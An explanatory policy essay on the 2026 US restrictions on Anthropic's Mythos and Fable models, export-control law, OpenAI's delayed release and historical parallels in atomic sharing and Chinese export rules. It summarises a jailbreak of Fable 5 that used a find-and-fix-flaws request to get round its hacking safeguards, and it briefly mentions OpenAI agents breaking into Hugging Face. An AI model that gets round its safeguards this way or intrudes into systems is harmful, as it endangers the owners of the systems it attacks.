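Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software, including code that human experts had studied for decades, and could combine several flaws into a working attack without human help. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for public release and instead gave it to twelve American technology and financial companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first. About forty more American software companies joined after Anthropic had consulted US security agencies, according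 to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that even with this small release, a few members of a private online forum got into the model without permission on the day of the announcement.

At the end of April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access, and the White House objected. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply: "Compute is not a constraint". If the Journal's sources were right, the government was partly protecting its own supply of computing power, which even friendly users can reduce, since every running copy needs chips.

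The objection had no legal force, and officials later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the firm had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. News reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the longer list damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic's next release.

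### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign an order on advanced AI in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

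The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days for two tasks. They must build a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, for models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies must also design a voluntary framework with three parts:

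1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The government therefore gets access first, the partners second and the public last. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else.

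Developers can decline to take part. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The term "covered frontier model" meant very little on the day Trump signed the order, because nobody had yet set the threshold. The tests are secret, so even with a threshold, a developer can't run them on its own model and has to rely on whatever results the government shares. The government has a good reason to keep them secret, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to score below the threshold. Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, warned of this in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from noticing if the tests measure the wrong thing.

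The benchmark also leaves out every danger except cyber attacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* summarises a broader system that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed eight days after the order. He wanted mandatory testing by a qualified third party for risks from cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

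### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but had safeguards that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew the release date and did not object.

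Two days later, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way to get round its safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. People familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, would not discuss the details.

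On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but the company refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified "national security threat". A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

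Talks in Washington ended without a deal on 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model again. Quartz (2026) puts the list at roughly 100 organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

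On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Neither side explained publicly what had changed in the model.

### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

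Lutnick had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, and take effect at once, without public consultation. The Bureau had used the same method to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

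The letter cited two legal provisions:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

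Export law's "deemed export" rule also treats a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. Sharing the technology with an Indian engineer in Seattle on a temporary visa would therefore count as an export to India.

Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals. Many users reached its models through other companies' products, where a request might come from any employee or customer. The ban also applied to foreigners in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Switching the models off was the only sure way to comply that evening.

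Whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this depends on what Anthropic was allegedly exporting. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model as possible exports.

The weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly stop Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to fix the model, from working on it. A model's answers might also count, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code could be such information. But the letter named the two models, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, and did not mention any particular kind of answer.

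That leaves access, which is the hardest to call an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites Bureau opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

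The government could reply that access can transfer part of a model, because a rival can use the model's answers to train its own, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run. A skilled person can do this with much labor, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code, so the essay argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access an export either. The analogy is weaker if distillation is common, and Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of it.

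Even if access were an export, the second provision would be an odd basis for the ban, because it concerns military intelligence in a few named countries, while the letter covered every foreign person everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military-intelligence services, but calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the order. A week later Lutnick withdrew the restrictions the company was challenging.

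### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic said that the government gave it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. By its account, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. This turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic said that no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. It doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would therefore stop nearly all new releases.

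Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and agreed that the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask and that the model was meant to answer.

The government's side described the jailbreak as much more serious. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access. An administration official said that other companies' models had not passed the bar that Mythos set.

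The disagreement was partly about what a small finding proves. A request to find and fix flaws can help an attacker as much as a defender. The flaws Amazon's researchers found may have been harmless in themselves but still shown a way to reach the rest of the underlying model's abilities. The public statements from June don't settle whether they showed one. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play the finding down, and officials called it grave without publishing the evidence.

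The jailbreak can't explain the whole letter. Mythos 5 already lacked some of Fable's safeguards, so a way round them was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from organisations the government had approved. The earlier quarrel over Anthropic's list of partners better explains why the letter included Mythos 5. The second letter also fits this explanation, since it says the department had assessed "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled item ends up with the wrong user.

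### GPT-5.6 Sol

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol, and the White House asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. A source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 25 June that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

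OpenAI agreed, and launched the limited version the next day. Altman announced it as "Bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. It also said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The general release followed on 9 July.

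No law required OpenAI to wait. But it received the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down the best models of its main competitor, Anthropic, which had refused a request before the shutdown.

| Model | What the government did | Who could use the model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Objected to about 70 new users in April, then approved a longer list | About 50 companies at the time of the objection |
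| Fable 5 | Required a licence for all foreign nationals from 12 to 30 June | No customers |
| Mythos 5 | Required the same licence, then exempted listed organisations on 26 June | No customers for two weeks, then roughly 100 organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asked OpenAI to limit the release from 26 June to 9 July | A small group of approved partners |

### Gold Eagle and the White House's denial

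The June order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. If dozens of companies search the same widely used program with powerful models, they will find many of the same flaws and send its maintainers duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the searching, confirm which flaws are real and decide which to repair first. The government launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. In its announcement, the White House (2026) described this work but did not mention choosing who could use a model.

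Three days later, the broadcaster CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now also needed the government's agreement before adding partners to Project Glasswing or to Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). A White House official denied this to reporters: "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

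The denial is not credible as a description of June. Lutnick attached a list of permitted users to his second letter and said he had approved Fable 5, and Altman described approvals for individual customers. The evidence that Gold Eagle would control access is weaker. Two unnamed people say it would, but the executive order and the official announcement give it only the job of coordinating repairs. The White House could have chosen users without giving that power to the clearinghouse.

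The official's claim that cooperation was voluntary is better supported, since the June order says so. But a company can also consider what might happen if it refuses. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported.

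### The August framework

On 4 August officials showed a draft of the voluntary framework to a group including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The framework was meant to replace June's improvised decisions, but the White House said it would not publish the document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

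Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Her source said the framework did not clearly define either condition. Developers would submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies.

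The review excludes open-weight models, which include most of the Chinese models that worry the US government. The government has little choice about those, because it can't ask Alibaba or Moonshot to delay a release by a month. American open-weight developers might gain from avoiding the review, but they might also lose customers who prefer a model that the government has examined. Nolan found that some developers didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

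The framework reportedly also limits how a developer's own employees can use a model during the review. This would address a weakness in the June orders, since a model can do harm before any customer uses it. The OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July were partly running on an unreleased model.

By then companies had started showing models to the government without an order. On 21 July Google said it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The August framework was meant to make this the normal route for later frontier models. It did not create a legal duty to wait, and the Bureau kept its power to send another letter.

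### Objections and replies

Many critics of the June orders accepted that a government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Anthropic said so in its statement protesting against the shutdown, but it wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Four members of Congress from both parties made a similar complaint on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether he had followed the consultation process in the export statute, what tests the order was based on, and whether his department had measured all models against the same standard.

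Kessler answered some of this in his testimony. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", that the government assesses frontier models independently, and that an "is informed" letter does not need other departments' approval. He also disputed that more regulation means more security. A defender of the June orders could add that writing a rule takes months, and that a dangerous model can do its damage in days. That justifies acting quickly the first time, but it is a poor reason to keep the rules secret two months later.

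The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) raises a practical objection, pointing out that the government reviewed Fable 5 before its release and then had it disabled within a day of a corporate complaint. A developer that submits a model early gives up time and confidential information, and expects some assurance in return that the government won't change its mind. After June, developers had less reason to rely on that assurance. Still, a review that found nothing can't oblige the government to ignore a flaw discovered later.

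Others argued that the restrictions hurt the wrong people. Organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to repair their software lost access overnight, while criminals and foreign laboratories could keep using whatever tools they had. Graylin and Rosenwasser argued in a July 2026 essay that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Later that month Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one independent test. Sacks, who had defended the June shutdown, wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race".

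This objection is stronger against a long restriction than a short one. A restriction can be useful without stopping a technology from spreading, if it gives banks and power companies time to repair the worst flaws in their systems. A delay of a few weeks could help them do that, but only if they have the model during the delay, and they did not have it from 12 to 26 June.

### Why the government acted

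The evidence that officials feared a real danger is fairly good. Anthropic itself had called Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release, the NSA had wanted controls before anyone mentioned a jailbreak, and the White House then restricted an OpenAI model that it thought equally capable. But the danger that Amazon's report revealed may have been much smaller than officials feared. The government had known about Fable 5 for weeks and let the launch go ahead. If the jailbreak was as limited as Anthropic says, it was a weak reason to disable the model everywhere.

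Caution under uncertainty explains more of what happened. The order of 2 June had given agencies until August to decide how to test models, so when Amazon called on 11 June, officials had no benchmark and no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. They could leave a possible cyber weapon online while they investigated, or impose a crude restriction that they could withdraw later. They chose the restriction and relaxed it twice in 18 days. Anthropic lost revenue and customers lost a service, but a successful attack on a bank would have been harder to reverse than either. Critics wanted a standard of evidence because the same reasoning would support a pause after almost any alarming report.

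Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic because it disliked the company. The two had spent the spring fighting over the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the shutdown. GDN Online carried a report that an official thought other AI companies were unlikely to face the same restrictions. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos in May, and the government did not restrict it.

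The treatment of GPT-5.6 counts against this view. Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June, and about a week later the White House asked his company to hold back its new model. The government's methods differed in large part because OpenAI agreed when asked, while Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5. Dislike may still have made officials quicker to threaten Anthropic and less willing to believe it. Besides a safer model, officials got a promise from Anthropic, recorded in Lutnick's second letter, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The shutdown therefore served as leverage, whatever its original purpose.

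National advantage is the remaining explanation. The April worry about computing power, the ban on foreign users and the return of Mythos 5 to approved organisations all suggest that the government wanted its own agencies and companies served first. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that concern about unauthorised Chinese access was also among the motives. But the administration had approved foreign users for Mythos before June, and by July it had let Anthropic and OpenAI release their models generally. A state trying to keep a lasting lead would have had little reason to do that. In practice, the administration sought a head start of a few weeks, during which Americans could repair their networks and the NSA could study what the models could do.

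## National self-interest: what to share with allies and rivals

The licence requirement of June 2026 applied to every foreigner, so it treated Anthropic's Canadian customers much like Chinese ones. A government that restricts a system this way can defend itself by pointing out whom it works for:

1. A government answers to its own citizens, and foreigners can't vote it out.
2. If it shares a powerful system abroad, most of the benefit, such as better medicine or more productive firms, goes to foreigners.
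3. If a foreign user misuses the system or lets it leak, the harm can reach the government's own citizens.
4. The government should therefore count foreign benefits little and foreign misuse heavily.

Let H be what its own citizens gain from foreign use, F what foreigners gain, and M the expected harm to its citizens from misuse and leaks. The government gives foreigners' gains a weight, w, between 0 and 1. It should share the system if

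H + wF > M

Suppose H is 1, F is 10 and M is 3. A government that valued foreigners' gains as much as its own citizens' would share, because 1 + 10 is more than 3. A government that valued them a tenth as much would refuse, because 1 + 1 is less than 3.

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, popularised the term "AI nationalism" in a 2018 essay. He predicted that as AI gained economic and military importance, governments would build up their own AI industries, block foreign takeovers and try to keep researchers at home. Much of this has happened. But even an entirely selfish government might want to share, because H may be large.

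### What a selfish state gains by sharing

The most obvious gain from selling a model abroad is income. Most of a model's cost comes before its first sale, so revenue from foreign customers helps pay for the next model. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. If the US government will allow sales to its main rival on those terms, it has even more reason to allow sales to its allies.

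Sharing also influences technical standards, because engineers build their products around whatever technology they can get. Qingqing Chen and Hong Yu Xiao (2026) studied how American sanctions on the Chinese company Huawei affected influence within 3GPP, the body that sets standards for mobile networks. They found that the sanctions, which were supposed to benefit American firms, reduced those firms' relative influence.

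A country also benefits when its allies have better defences. American banks exchange data with European banks all day, so an intruder in one network may find a way into the other.

Finally, a refused customer may go to a rival. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, received money from the Japanese government's national AI programme. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files show Rakuten built it on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. Better access to American models might not have prevented this, though, because Rakuten needed weights it could adapt, and the leading American developers mostly sell answers from models they run themselves.

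### Britain and the atomic bomb

The United States faced this choice with its closest ally in the 1940s, and it changed its mind several times.

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD concluded that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade American officials to take the idea seriously. That October President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort, but the British were slow to reply because they thought they would give more than they gained. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, was warning Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" and that it should agree to a merger while it still had something to offer.

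He was too late. The Americans no longer needed much help, and in January 1943 they began giving Britain only information it could use in the current war. They also suspected that the British wanted the research for a post-war atomic power industry, partly because the head of the British project came from the chemical company ICI. So the first cut in sharing came more from commercial rivalry and Britain's loss of bargaining power than from fear of leaks.

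Roosevelt and Churchill repaired the partnership in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. The incentive this time was to win the war sooner and maintain good relations between the allies. About two dozen scientists from the British mission went to Los Alamos, including the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs.

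In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed another note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, promising full collaboration on atomic energy for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died seven months later. His staff had misfiled the American copy, so the British had to send a photocopy to prove the note existed.

Congress knew almost nothing about these promises when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The Act made it a crime to give atomic secrets to any foreign country, including Britain. Members of Congress wanted to keep the American monopoly, and they had fresh evidence that sharing was risky. In March 1946, London police had arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working in Canada. By Churchill's account, McMahon later told him there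 would have been no such law if the senator had seen the Quebec Agreement.

Britain then decided to build its own bomb. When ministers discussed the cost in October 1946, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, reportedly said that Britain had to have the weapon with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". He didn't want another foreign secretary to be spoken to the way James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had just spoken to him. Status and independence seem to have mattered as much as the Soviet threat. A small group of ministers made the formal decision in January 1947, without telling the rest of the cabinet.

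Britain still had a claim on uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the Americans wanted. In January 1948 it gave up most of its share for two years, along with its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return it received technical information in nine limited areas. Talks about a fuller partnership collapsed after Fuchs confessed in January 1950. Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

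The United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958. The Soviet Union had just launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and Washington wanted stronger allies. Congress amended the law so that the government could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own. In practice that meant Britain, which got American help only after showing it could do without it. The United States had refused to help when Britain needed the information most.

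### The offer to the Soviet Union

The United States also offered to share atomic technology with its main rival, on conditions. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed his delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, destroy those it had and hand over what it knew. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment for cheating.

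The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal to reverse the order, banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks before discussing controls. Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Stalin had his own bomb project under way and didn't want foreign inspectors near it. If he had accepted the plan, he would have given up that project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more.

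The UN's atomic commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet consent to work, and it was never adopted. Historians disagree about whether Baruch ruined a real chance of agreement by demanding that no country be able to veto penalties for violations. I doubt he did, because the two sides would still have disagreed about who should disarm first.

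### Bostrom on openness

Sharing a finished weapon design helps one recipient, but AI developers can also publish their work for everyone. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examines the consequences.

 He asked what would be best for the world, not for one country, and his answer differs between the near and the distant future.

He expects openness to do mostly good in the short term. Copying an idea or a program costs almost nothing, so publishing it lets more people use it. Developers may invest less if they can't keep the profits, but many publish anyway, because good researchers want to work where they can publish.

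The long-term effects of openness are harder to judge. Openness probably brings advanced AI sooner, which helps people who would otherwise die before seeing its benefits. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations will care much less about when it arrives than about whether the transition goes well. Openness also makes it harder for one group to monopolise the technology, and lets outsiders work on safety with up-to-date methods.

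Bostrom, however, warns that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrives. Rivals could catch up by reading the leader's research, and the leader might then lose if it used any safety method that delayed its system or limited what the system could do.

He is more favourable to openness about safety techniques and about a project's goals. Even a selfish government has reason to share safety techniques, since an accident in a rival's laboratory could harm its own citizens. But some of these techniques also make a system more useful. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control and easier to sell.

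Giving an ally access to a running model doesn't reveal its code or the science behind it, so it should help competitors catch up much less than publication would. The main exception is distillation, where the ally, or a spy there, uses the model's outputs to train another model.

### How allies sought access to Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, most allied governments could not examine it. Politico asked officials from eight European cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's had opened talks with the company, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency learned something about how the model worked but did not get to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it before the launch. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes the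 British government as the only party outside the United States known to have access at that stage.

By May, access to the model had become a diplomatic issue. Three Japanese banks reportedly got access after the US treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. Anthropic had refused EU regulators access, and the French company Mistral was discussing a similar model with European banks. OpenAI gave the EU access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model.

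Anthropic then told the European Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, and the Commission raised the matter with Washington. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that the United States was said to oppose sharing the model with any foreign government. That is hard to reconcile with Britain's access, so officials may have objected to particular governments or terms. The Europeans were also worried about how much of their systems Anthropic could see while the model searched them for flaws, and this was discussed in the talks.

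The June shutdown interrupted all this. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the phrase "wake-up call" in its headline. Two weeks later, listed American organisations were the first users to regain access to Mythos 5.

In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The EU got access after five months of negotiations, and ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

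Britain probably did better than the rest of Europe because its institute could find faults that Anthropic and the US government wanted to know about. That advantage may not last. Sir John Anderson gave a similar warning in 1942 about what Britain could contribute to atomic research with the United States.

### Selling the stack, guarding the frontier

The Trump administration promoted American AI abroad while restricting some models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it called for exporting whole packages of chips, models and software to friendly countries, reasoning that they would otherwise buy from rivals. An executive order that month told the Commerce Department to organise these exports. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites the plan as a sign that governments now treat openness as a strategic priority.

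American chip policy is more restrictive than the slogan suggests. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against Chinese companies renting American chips in third countries. A data centre anywhere will need a licence for covered chips if it gives companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for smuggling, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements.

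That exemption reconciles the two halves of the policy. An American company can sell computing in Malaysia, earn money there and keep local customers from turning to Huawei, while the US government can still order the company to stop. The government is more reluctant to allow a sale when it would keep less control afterward.

### China and its open-weight models

Chinese developers took the opposite course and gave away many of their best models. June Yoon explained why in a March 2025 Financial Times article, *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*. Developers around the world would improve the models at their own expense, including on hardware that American sanctions didn't cover, and free models would undercut American companies that charged for theirs. Yoon thought Chinese firms might eventually close their models to earn money, and that Beijing might have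 its own reasons to reconsider.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a cycle that supports the second prediction. China's leaders loosen the rules to help industry grow when they feel technologically weak, and tighten control when they feel strong.

In mid-2026 China showed signs of both sharing its AI models and restricting them. In July, twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, through which China could spread its models. By August, Reuters had reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* treated the report as a possible first step toward restrictions but cautioned that it was not conclusive.

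A formal proposal followed on 16 October. The commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the AI items, the draft would ban six and require licences for 17, according to a Beijing law firm's analysis, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans cover AI that generates malicious code for attacking critical systems, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". A developer would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

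- **Computing:** its training used at least 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order.
- **Size:** it has at least two trillion parameters, or weights.
- **Rank:** it is in the global top ten on a mainstream measure, which could be overall performance, safety or even the number of requests it handles.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition in October, but four met the second. The third condition is vague enough to cover many other models.

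The exemptions matter more than the thresholds. A ministry spokesman told the state news agency Xinhua that publishing AI technology as open source would get an automatic licence, so a company could in effect export as soon as it filed. He said the rules would not cover technology already in the public domain, or selling foreigners access to a model through an app or a programming interface. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines would need a licence (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

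China's draft thus does not restrict foreign use of a model that stays on the developer's computers, which is what Washington restricted in June. It concentrates on transfers of the technology itself, but would let a company publish that technology to the whole world more easily than sell it privately to one customer. This makes more sense as a way to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese know-how and to give officials advance notice of every important release than as a way to keep Chinese models out of foreign hands.

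The Chinese government already gets that notice, because since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies, even though the list is only a draft. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account run by the state broadcaster and quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Catherine Thorbecke interprets this as Beijing making clear that it can stop these transfers, though it isn't doing so.

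Companies have become more careful since then. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that in November Alibaba introduced its new flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their models. The draft may have prompted these changes, but Alibaba had already kept a top model closed earlier in the year, apparently for business reasons. The companies also had a safety reason, because hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. On 20 November the list was still a draft, and the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described even the scope of the registration duty as unsettled.

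### Whether to give an ally access

Suppose an ally asks for access to a state's best system. Sharing brings a gain in common defence, G, but there is a probability p that the system leaks to a rival, which would cost the state L. If the state refuses, there is a probability q that the ally builds its own system or adopts a rival's, which would cost the state C in lost sales and influence. Sharing is worth G − pL and refusing is worth −qC, so the state should share if

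G + qC > pL

| Situation | Value of sharing | Value of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: G = 3, p = 10%, L = 40, q = 30%, C = 5 | −1 | −1.5 | Share |
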